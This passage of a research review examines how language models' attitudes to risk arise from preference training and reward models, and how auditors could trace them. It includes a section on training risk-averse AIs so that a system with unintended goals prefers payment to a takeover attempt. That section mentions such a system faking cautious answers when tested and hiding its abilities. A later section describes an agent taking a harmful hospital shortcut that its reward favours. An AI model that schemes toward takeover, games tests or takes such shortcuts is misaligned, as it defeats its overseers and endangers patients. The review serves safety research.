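The tuned models were slightly more cautious by default, but the larger change was that they responded more strongly to a role. The gap between the aggressive and cautious roles grew from about 10 points to 27 for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. The tuned models' lottery choices also followed a utility curve more closely. Wang, Li and Chen warn that a fitted curve describes a model's attitude to risk only if it predicts the model's choices well, which is doubtful for the base models.

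The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF on these changes. The paper's abstract reports that RLHF-aligned models fit utility curves worse than instruction-tuned ones. But apart from the base models, the models that fit badly are a mathematics model and a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The tuned Qwen model, which the researchers describe as trained to align with human preferences, fits fairly well. Tuned and base models also received differently formatted prompts, which could explain part of the gap.

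Wang, Li and Chen then tried to give six models a chosen attitude to risk. They picked six target utility curves and generated noisy choices between lotteries from each. Showing a model up to 40 of these choices in its prompt did not bring its own choices closer to the target, but training on them did. With a logarithmic target, the Llama model matched 83.4% of new choices after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the target's choice, and 92.2% after DPO. The best achievable score was 94.3% because of the noise. DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. DPO could also produce the opposite attitude to risk. With a strongly risk-seeking target, the same Llama model matched 98.3% of choices.

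DPO succeeded here using only comparisons because every option in the dataset was a lottery with stated odds, so the labels directly showed which gambles the target would accept. Ordinary preference data, in which annotators compare finished answers, contain no such labels, so the earlier argument that comparisons leave the attitude to risk open still applies to them.

The new attitudes carried over only partly to other subjects. On a questionnaire about five areas of life, models trained towards different targets differed most in their willingness to take financial risks, and differed much less on health, recreation, ethics and social life. This is probably because the training lotteries were all about money.

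None of the studies covered here isolates the effect of the comparison model or the reward normalization on a language model's choices between gambles. Bereket and Leskovec came closest when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but they measured stated probabilities rather than choices. Mikaelson and colleagues also do not establish which training practices moved newer models towards risk neutrality. The distortions derived in earlier sections may therefore contribute to the measured risk attitudes, but these experiments neither confirm nor rule this out.

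### Utilities fitted to a model's own choices

A different approach starts with a model's preferences among guaranteed outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times per prompt, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then fitted Thurstone's model with a separate mean and standard deviation for each outcome, as does the version of distributional preference learning that uses normal distributions.

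The fit was better for larger models. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether fitted utilities behave like von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities by adding lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, to the list of options. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices between it and other options. If the model ranks lotteries by expected utility, a lottery's fitted utility should equal the average utility of its outcomes. The average gap between the two was smaller in more capable models. The gap was also smaller in these models for events with unstated odds, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, where the event's utility should equal an average over the possible candidates.

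The lottery test matters because, without it, the spacing of the utilities comes from the assumed noise curve. Mazeika and colleagues note that preferences among guaranteed outcomes determine only the order of the utilities.

Choices between lotteries can show that the curve is wrong. In the earlier example with frequencies of 90% and 99%, the normal and logistic curves implied opposite preferences between B and an even chance of A or C. The model's choice between those two options would rule out one of the curves.

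A small average discrepancy is weaker evidence that the curve is right. If two outcomes are close in utility, any lottery that the model ranks between them must have a utility near their average, whatever the curve. A stronger test would use outcomes that are far apart in utility and check whether a different noise curve fits the lotteries better.

The choice frequencies reflect the order of the options as well as noise in the model's preferences. Some models always pick the first option, or always the second, when they have no clear favourite. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference and average over the two orders, which improved the fit for many models. But suppose a model picks x every time when x comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The average is 70%, and the fit attributes all of it to a difference in utility, although part of it comes from the position of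 the options. A completely decisive model creates another problem, because a frequency of 100% gives no finite estimate of the difference in utility. The researchers' procedure helps by concentrating on pairs with similar utilities, but the estimated difference between the best and worst outcomes then depends on adding up many small estimates.

Some conclusions from these utilities don't depend on the spacing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In principle, such an exchange rate depends only on which options the model finds equally good, so stretching the scale wouldn't change it. But to calculate the rate, they fitted a curve on which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. If that curve were a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, saving 10 people for certain would be as good as an even chance of saving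 1 or 100, which saves 50.5 on average. This strong aversion to risk does depend on the spacing, and only choices between gambles over lives could confirm it.

Mikaelson and colleagues argue more broadly that existing research doesn't support the idea that a language model has one stable utility function. They also cite evidence that models' stated preferences correlate only weakly with what the models do as agents, and that models can often recognize artificial tests. Mazeika and colleagues do have evidence of stability, since the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed similar across seven languages and many changes of wording and labels. Their evidence that these utilities predict behavior is less complete. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option somewhat more than 60% of the time.

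They also trained a model to change its preferences. They simulated a citizens' assembly with a language model, using profiles based on US census data, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the assembly's votes. Agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on new questions. The training targets were the shares of six simulated citizens who chose each option. As with ordinary annotators, these shares reflect how much the citizens disagreed, not how much was at stake for them.

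### Training systems to avoid risk

Some researchers want developers to choose a system's attitude to risk deliberately. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and MacAskill propose training AI systems to be averse to risk in resources, such as money and computing power. They worry that a system with goals its developers didn't intend might try to seize control. They suggest paying such a system to cooperate, which is affordable only if the system prefers a small but likely payment to an enormous but unlikely gain.

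They recommend the utility curve u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw), where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets its aversion to risk. The curve has constant absolute risk aversion, so the system's attitude to a given gamble doesn't change as it gets richer. It also never rises above 1, however large w becomes. Suppose a takeover would succeed with probability p and leave the system with nothing if it failed. The expected utility of trying is then almost exactly p. If the system believes that people will pay a promised sum x with probability q, cooperating is worth q(1 − exp(−αx)). It therefore cooperates when

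x > −(1/α) · ln(1 − p/q).

With α = 0.01, a 50% chance of a successful takeover and a 51% chance of payment, the required payment is about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day at a 10% discount rate. If the system were 90% sure of being paid, $82 would be enough. A risk-neutral system with a 51% chance of payment would demand 98% of what it could gain from a takeover. An earlier section treated saturation as a defect because it hid the size of disasters, but here the flattening is intentional and applies to gains.

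The models in the benchmark don't follow this curve. For a gamble between $5 and $15, an agent with α = 0.01 would give up about 1% of the average payoff, and for a gamble between $5 million and $15 million it would give up almost 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% on the first gamble and about 24% on the second, so it was more cautious than the target at low stakes and much less cautious at high ones.

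The formula also implies that no sum is large enough to deter a system that thinks a takeover is at least as likely to succeed as people are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments wouldn't restrain an extremely powerful system that was sure of success. They reply that less powerful systems will probably come first and could reveal their unintended goals or help with safety research in return for payment. Developers could raise q by publicly keeping their promises over a long period, which is easier when the promised sums are small.

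A system that was too averse to risk might steal a small sum that it was almost sure to get away with rather than wait for a larger but less certain payment. Thornley and MacAskill compare a 99% chance of stealing $10 with a 51% chance of being paid $394. With α = 0.01, the system waits for the payment, but with α above about 0.07 it would steal. If α were 10,000 times smaller than 0.01, the required payment would still be only about $3.94 million, which they think a developer could afford for a very capable system. Developers could therefore aim for a wide range of α, and the system's preferences would not have to match the curve exactly.

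Caution may not make a system less useful. Thornley and MacAskill point out that people are typically risk-averse about money and don't fully share their employers' goals, yet employers can pay them to do good work. They add that payment could give a system with unintended goals a reason to stop hiding its abilities. The comparison is helpful but limited, since employees face laws and competitors that a very capable system might not.

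The proposal depends most on whether the training would generalize. Developers can't train a system on real opportunities to take over the world, so they would have to use small gambles and hope that the risk aversion extends to enormous ones. Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic, partly because risk aversion is easy to reward accurately. A developer who knows the odds and payoffs can calculate which choice the target curve favours.

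Researchers tested this kind of generalization in 2026. Training on low-stakes gambles raised the share of safe choices at astronomical stakes from 2% to about 70%, 52% or 39%, depending on the training method. This shows that the attitude can extend far beyond the training data. But even with the best method, the system did not choose the safe option about 30% of the time. At that rate, it would have only about a 17% chance of choosing safely in all of five independent choices.

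The result also concerns answers to questions about gambles, and a system may act differently from how it answers. Wang, Li and Chen found only weak transfer outside finance, and a takeover attempt may resemble a money lottery even less than a health decision does. A system with unintended goals would also have a reason to give risk-averse answers whenever it suspected a test, because they would make its developers trust it more.

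## Auditing where a system's risk attitude came from

To find the source of a system's attitude to risk, an auditor has to examine three things separately:

- The reward model's spacing: how far apart it places good, ordinary and disastrous outcomes.
- The training objective: what training does with those numbers, through curves, clipping, normalization, the KL penalty and the rule for combining rewards.
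- The policy's behaviour: which gambles the trained system takes.

Suppose a chatbot says that 10 tokens for certain are as good as a 50% chance of 20. It may have learned this from arithmetic problems, where a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1, whether the problem is about two tokens or two million. In that case, its risk neutrality about tokens is no evidence of how the reward model scores disasters.

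Now suppose the same system manages a hospital's prescriptions and can take a shortcut that has a 1% chance of causing a fatal error. As in the earlier disaster example, success has a learned reward of 0.405, while the error has a learned reward of only −4.6 despite a true loss of 1,000 units. The shortcut's expected learned reward is about +0.35, so training favours it. Using the true loss would give about −9.6. An auditor who tested only token gambles would call the system neutral and miss this.

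Conversely, a system may refuse the shortcut because of what it learned from human writing, even though its reward model gives the shortcut a higher score.

### A procedure in five steps

The procedure in the table is a proposal, but researchers have already carried out parts of it.

| Step | Input | Output | What a change would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the comparisons | The original labels and a second link function | The gambles on which the two fitted rewards disagree | Those choices depend on the assumed link |
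| Score a described gamble | Descriptions of a gamble and of each outcome, as answers to one prompt | The gamble's reward minus the average reward of its outcomes | A gap means that the reward model treats gambles on paper differently from training on outcomes |
| Add rare disasters | Outcomes of increasing severity, each with a small probability | The highest acceptable chance of each disaster, for the reward and for the policy | A limit that falls with severity means that severity counts, and a flat one suggests saturation |
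| Retrain with a changed rule | The same data and starting model, with a different normalization or combination rule | The gambles on which the two policies disagree | The rule is a cause of those choices |
| Compare with people | The same gambles for the system and the people it represents | The difference between their certainty equivalents | The system's attitude differs from theirs, for whatever reason |

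Only the retraining step requires a new policy, so a developer can leave it until the cheaper steps have narrowed down the likely causes.

### Refitting A, B and C

In the earlier example, annotators preferred B to A 90% of the time and C to A 99% of the time. The logistic, normal and linear links put B's value between 48% and 82% of the way from A's to C's. When the chance of C lies in that range, the choice of link determines whether the system prefers a gamble between A and C to getting B for certain.

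An even gamble falls inside the disputed range, so the auditor should also collect direct comparisons of C with B. Suppose C wins 85% of them, and each pair has the same number of comparisons. Fitting each link to all three frequencies by maximum likelihood gives these results:

| Link | B's position from two frequencies | B's position from three | Fitted rates for B over A, C over A, C over B |
|---|---|---|---|
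| Logistic | 48% | 56% | 91%, 98%, 86% |
| Normal | 55% | 55% | 90%, 99%, 85% |
| Linear | 82% | 58% | 78%, 99%, 71% |

B now beats an even gamble under all three links, and the choice between B and a gamble depends on the link only when the chance of C is between 55% and 58%. The linear link's predictions are off by more than ten percentage points for two of the frequencies, so a few hundred labels would be enough to reject it. Those labels could hardly distinguish the logistic link from the normal one, but that no longer affects the choice between B and an even gamble.

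An auditor can learn the link curve from the comparisons instead of picking alternatives by hand. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) fits the curve along with the strengths of the items, using an algorithm that averages neighbouring values whenever they break the rising order. With only three outcomes, such a flexible curve would show little more than that B is closer to C than to A. Comparisons among more outcomes would narrow the range.

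Published experiments on link functions cover part of this step. Kallus designed methods to work without a known link, but one of them, like DPO, did worse when the true curve moved away from the logistic, because its practical version used a logistic loss. An auditor should therefore check that a second fit doesn't reintroduce the original curve.

In Zhang and Ying's robot experiments, the method closest to ordinary RLHF trains a separate reward model. On one robot, it scored about 195 whether the labels came from a logistic or a linear link, while the best methods scored about 3,000. Performance that poor can't show whether the link matters. Both studies measured how well the policies did their tasks, but an audit of risk would also have to list the gambles on which the policies disagree.

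### Scoring words, gambles and disasters

Auditors who have the reward model can test the spacing of its scores directly. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every word, word fragment and symbol in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 answers per model. The average score ranged from about −30 for one model to 17 for another. Raw scores therefore can't be compared across models, but an auditor can compare the ratios between gaps in each model's scores.

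Most answers scored low, and a few scored far above the rest. In eight of the ten models, scores rose more steeply with emotional tone among positive words than among negative ones. For example, one model gave "love" a score of 4.34, "pathologist" −9.25 and "massacres" −9.31. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the models were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words, although only half showed this clearly.

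Christian and colleagues think finer distinctions among high-scoring answers may suit RLHF, because RLHF trains a policy to seek high rewards. But they worry that asking annotators only which answer is better, not which is worse, leaves reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. This is a serious weakness for gambles, because the size of the worst loss often decides whether a risk is worth taking.

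However, these scores measure how well a word answers the question, not how bad the thing it names would be. "Pathologist" and "massacres" are both poor answers. To measure how far apart a system scores disasters of different severity, an auditor should score complete answers that would cause harm if someone followed them, such as prescriptions with increasingly dangerous doses.

If a harmful dose and a lethal one get the same score, the auditor can look inside the reward model. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses probes, small models that predict a property from another model's internal state, to test what reward models represent about six dimensions of preference. A probe for severity could show whether the reward model distinguishes the two doses internally. If it does, the difference is lost only in the final score, and retraining the last layer on better labels might restore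 it.

Mazeika and colleagues used a language model's choices to compare the utility of a described gamble with the average utility of its outcomes. The same test would work on a reward model's scores. Suppose the model gives "the patient recovers" a reward of 4, "the patient does not improve" 0, and an even chance of either 1.2. The outcomes average 2, so the gamble scores 0.8 less than their average. The same reward model would teach different attitudes to risk depending on what training scores. The gamble would earn an average of 2 if training scores finished outcomes, but 1.2 if it scores a written plan before anyone knows the result.

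All three descriptions must answer the same prompt, because scores for different prompts can differ by an arbitrary constant. The auditor should also vary the wording. Christian, Kirk and colleagues found that most of their models gave higher scores to more common words, so a change in vocabulary could look like a change in risk attitude.

The test with rare disasters checks for saturation. Suppose the reward model scores a dose that makes one patient ill 4.5 below an ordinary answer, and doses that kill one patient or a hundred 4.6 below it. For an improvement worth 0.405, the system would be trained to accept up to an 8.3% chance of the illness and up to an 8.1% chance of either fatal outcome. These limits are almost the same, although the harms are very different.

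The auditor would then offer the policy the same choices. If the policy accepted only a 0.01% chance of a hundred deaths, its caution would have to come from something other than the reward model's spacing. If the reward model's limits fell steeply with severity but the policy's stayed flat, the auditor would first suspect clipping and normalization. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only gambles with even odds. They recommend testing very unlikely extreme outcomes next because these are particularly relevant to safety.

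### Retraining and causes that hide each other

Bereket and Leskovec's experiment, which removed only GRPO's division by the standard deviation, is a good example to follow for the retraining step. An auditor studying risk attitude would likewise change one part of training, then measure the system's choices between gambles. To test a rule for combining reward models, a developer could train one policy on the mean of several models' scores and another on the minimum.

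Changing one rule at a time can miss a cause when another rule has the same effect. The table compares the earlier action, which usually gains 1 but loses 1,000 one time in a hundred, with a safe action worth 0. It shows which action training favours with groups of eight answers.

| | Rewards clipped at −10 | No clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Division by the standard deviation | risky action | risky action |
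| No division | risky action | safe action |

Suppose a developer's program both clips and divides, and the system's choice reverses only when both steps are removed. An auditor who removed one step at a time would see no change and might conclude that neither matters. To be sure of finding such combinations among ten on/off settings, a developer would have to train 1,024 versions, and more if random variation meant repeating each run. Small models take less compute to train, but their results may not hold for large ones.

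Developers usually treat DPO's β parameter as the strength of the KL penalty. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β sets both the assumed noise in the labels and the size of the training updates. At the start of training, the slope of the loss is β/2, so dividing β by 20 makes the first updates 20 times smaller.

When Kruzhilov trained a model with 4 billion parameters at a fixed learning rate, the policy moved further from the starting model with β = 0.002 than with β = 0.01 (a KL divergence of 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54). At much smaller values of β it barely moved, although a smaller β is usually expected to let it move further. So if a lower β changes a system's choices between gambles, an auditor can't tell whether the assumed noise or the amount of training caused the change. Kruzhilov proposes a loss that has the same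 best policy but lets developers set the two separately.

Replacing the link in DPO causes a similar problem. At equal rewards, the slope of the loss is 0.5β with the logistic link and about 0.8β with the normal link. With the same learning rate, the normal link therefore makes the first updates 1.6 times as large.

Some of the spacing may come from the language model a reward model is built on, rather than from preference training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. The Llama versions favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The researchers traced the difference to the original language models and found it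 surprisingly durable during preference training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that reward models slightly favour answers written by the language model they started from.

Neither study measured attitudes to risk, but both give auditors a reason to repeat each refit with a different starting model. If changing only the starting model reverses a choice between gambles, the annotators' labels can't have determined that choice.

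### Behaviour and access

The policy's behaviour can also mislead an auditor, because fitting one utility scale to its choices assumes that it has only one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds evidence against that assumption, and its statistical model also treats some choices as coin flips.

Suppose A is worth 0 and C is worth 1, and a system values B at 0.9 half the time and at 0.1 the other half. If it has to choose between B and an even gamble on A or C, it picks each half the time and looks risk-neutral. The auditor can detect the mixture by changing the odds. A risk-neutral system that always values B at 0.5 would choose B when the chance of C is 30% and the gamble when it is 70%, but this system would split evenly both times.

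A system's answers to described gambles may not predict what it does, so Mikaelson and colleagues plan to test whether a model's risk profile predicts behaviour such as exploiting flaws in a reward. An auditor could make the prescription shortcut available in a simulated hospital, without stating the odds as a puzzle, and count how often the system takes it.

Outsiders can usually test only a system's behaviour. Few reward models have been made public, and none of the ten in the 2025 vocabulary study came from a developer of leading chatbots. But if the weights of both a policy and its starting model are public, an outsider can calculate the implied reward for an answer from the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two models give it.

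Christian, Thompson and colleagues used this method to compare language models. The raw ratios can be huge for meaningless answers that neither model would give, so they weighted each logarithm by the answer's average probability under the two models. This weighting worked well for finding differences in ordinary answers, but it is a poor way to measure disasters, because an answer with a probability of one in a million gets almost no weight, however catastrophic it would be. The implied reward also mixes the effects of the reward model, the normalization and everything else that changed between the two models, so it can't replace access to the training process.

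### The user's attitude or the maker's

Comparing a system with people requires deciding whose attitude to risk it should have. Rethink Priorities describes two views. In the first, the system is a proxy for its user and should copy the user's attitude. In the second, it is an off-the-shelf tool for getting good results, and its makers should set or limit its attitude.

The case for a proxy is strongest if people value their attitudes to risk for their own sake. Suppose a cautious client's financial adviser secretly gambles the client's savings and earns slightly more than a safe investment would have. If the client cares only about money, they have lost nothing. But if they also care about not taking such risks, the adviser has wronged them despite the profit. An assistant that sends emails or arranges meetings in someone's name also needs to act as that person would, or it will misrepresent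 them.

An auditor of a proxy should compare it with each user, because averages can hide errors. If one user values a fair coin flip between $0 and $100 at $30 and another values it at $70, a proxy that values it at $50 for both matches their average but is off by $20 for each. The auditor also needs to know how much each user's own answers vary, as they did in the repeated surveys of financial risk tolerance. Rethink Priorities adds that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones, so the auditor should compare the proxy with users' real decisions where possible.

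Whether people accept a gamble can also depend on how many times they can take it. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750, which many people would refuse once but accept a hundred times. The average gain is $125 per flip (the report says $250), and a hundred flips have only about a 7% chance of losing money overall. A proxy that learns from one refusal and then refuses each of a hundred flips may give its user an outcome they don't want. An auditor should therefore ask about the whole series as well as single choices.

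One argument for a tool is that an attitude to risk is only a strategy for getting what one wants, and people can choose poor strategies. For example, someone saving for retirement may end up with far less money by avoiding every short-term loss. Makers can also test a fixed attitude before selling the system and rule out reckless settings that would endanger other people, such as one that lets a driving system speed because its passenger would.

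Rethink Priorities compares such tools to a menu of investment funds. In a hypothetical example from the brokerage Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 grew to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The largest loss along the way was 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44% for the aggressive one. A travel agent's record could show how many flights its users missed and how long they waited at airports.

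For a tool, an auditor would measure these results and check that the system keeps to its advertised attitude. Mikaelson and colleagues' risk profiles offer a format for reporting the second check. They record a model's average distance from risk neutrality, how much its attitude changes between domains, and whether it switches from the gamble to the sure option sharply or gradually.

Rethink Priorities lists seven ways to set a system's risk attitude, from full deference to the user to one fixed attitude for everyone. The options in between include copying the user within limits, default settings that users can partly adjust, and menus of fixed attitudes. For agents whose actions can harm other people, copying the user within limits is easier to defend than full deference, because users can't consent to risks on behalf of others. The auditor then has to measure how well the system matches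 its user's risk attitude within the limits and check whether it ever goes beyond them.

Makers also need a default for users whose attitudes to risk they don't know. Buchak argues that someone deciding for such a person should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. For example, a carpool driver whose seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive without fixing the belts, but doesn't need permission to fix them and arrive late. Rethink Priorities replies that lost opportunities harm people too, so giving losses more weight than missed gains already assumes a strong aversion to risk. An audit of a cautious default should therefore report the gains that users missed as well as the losses they avoided.
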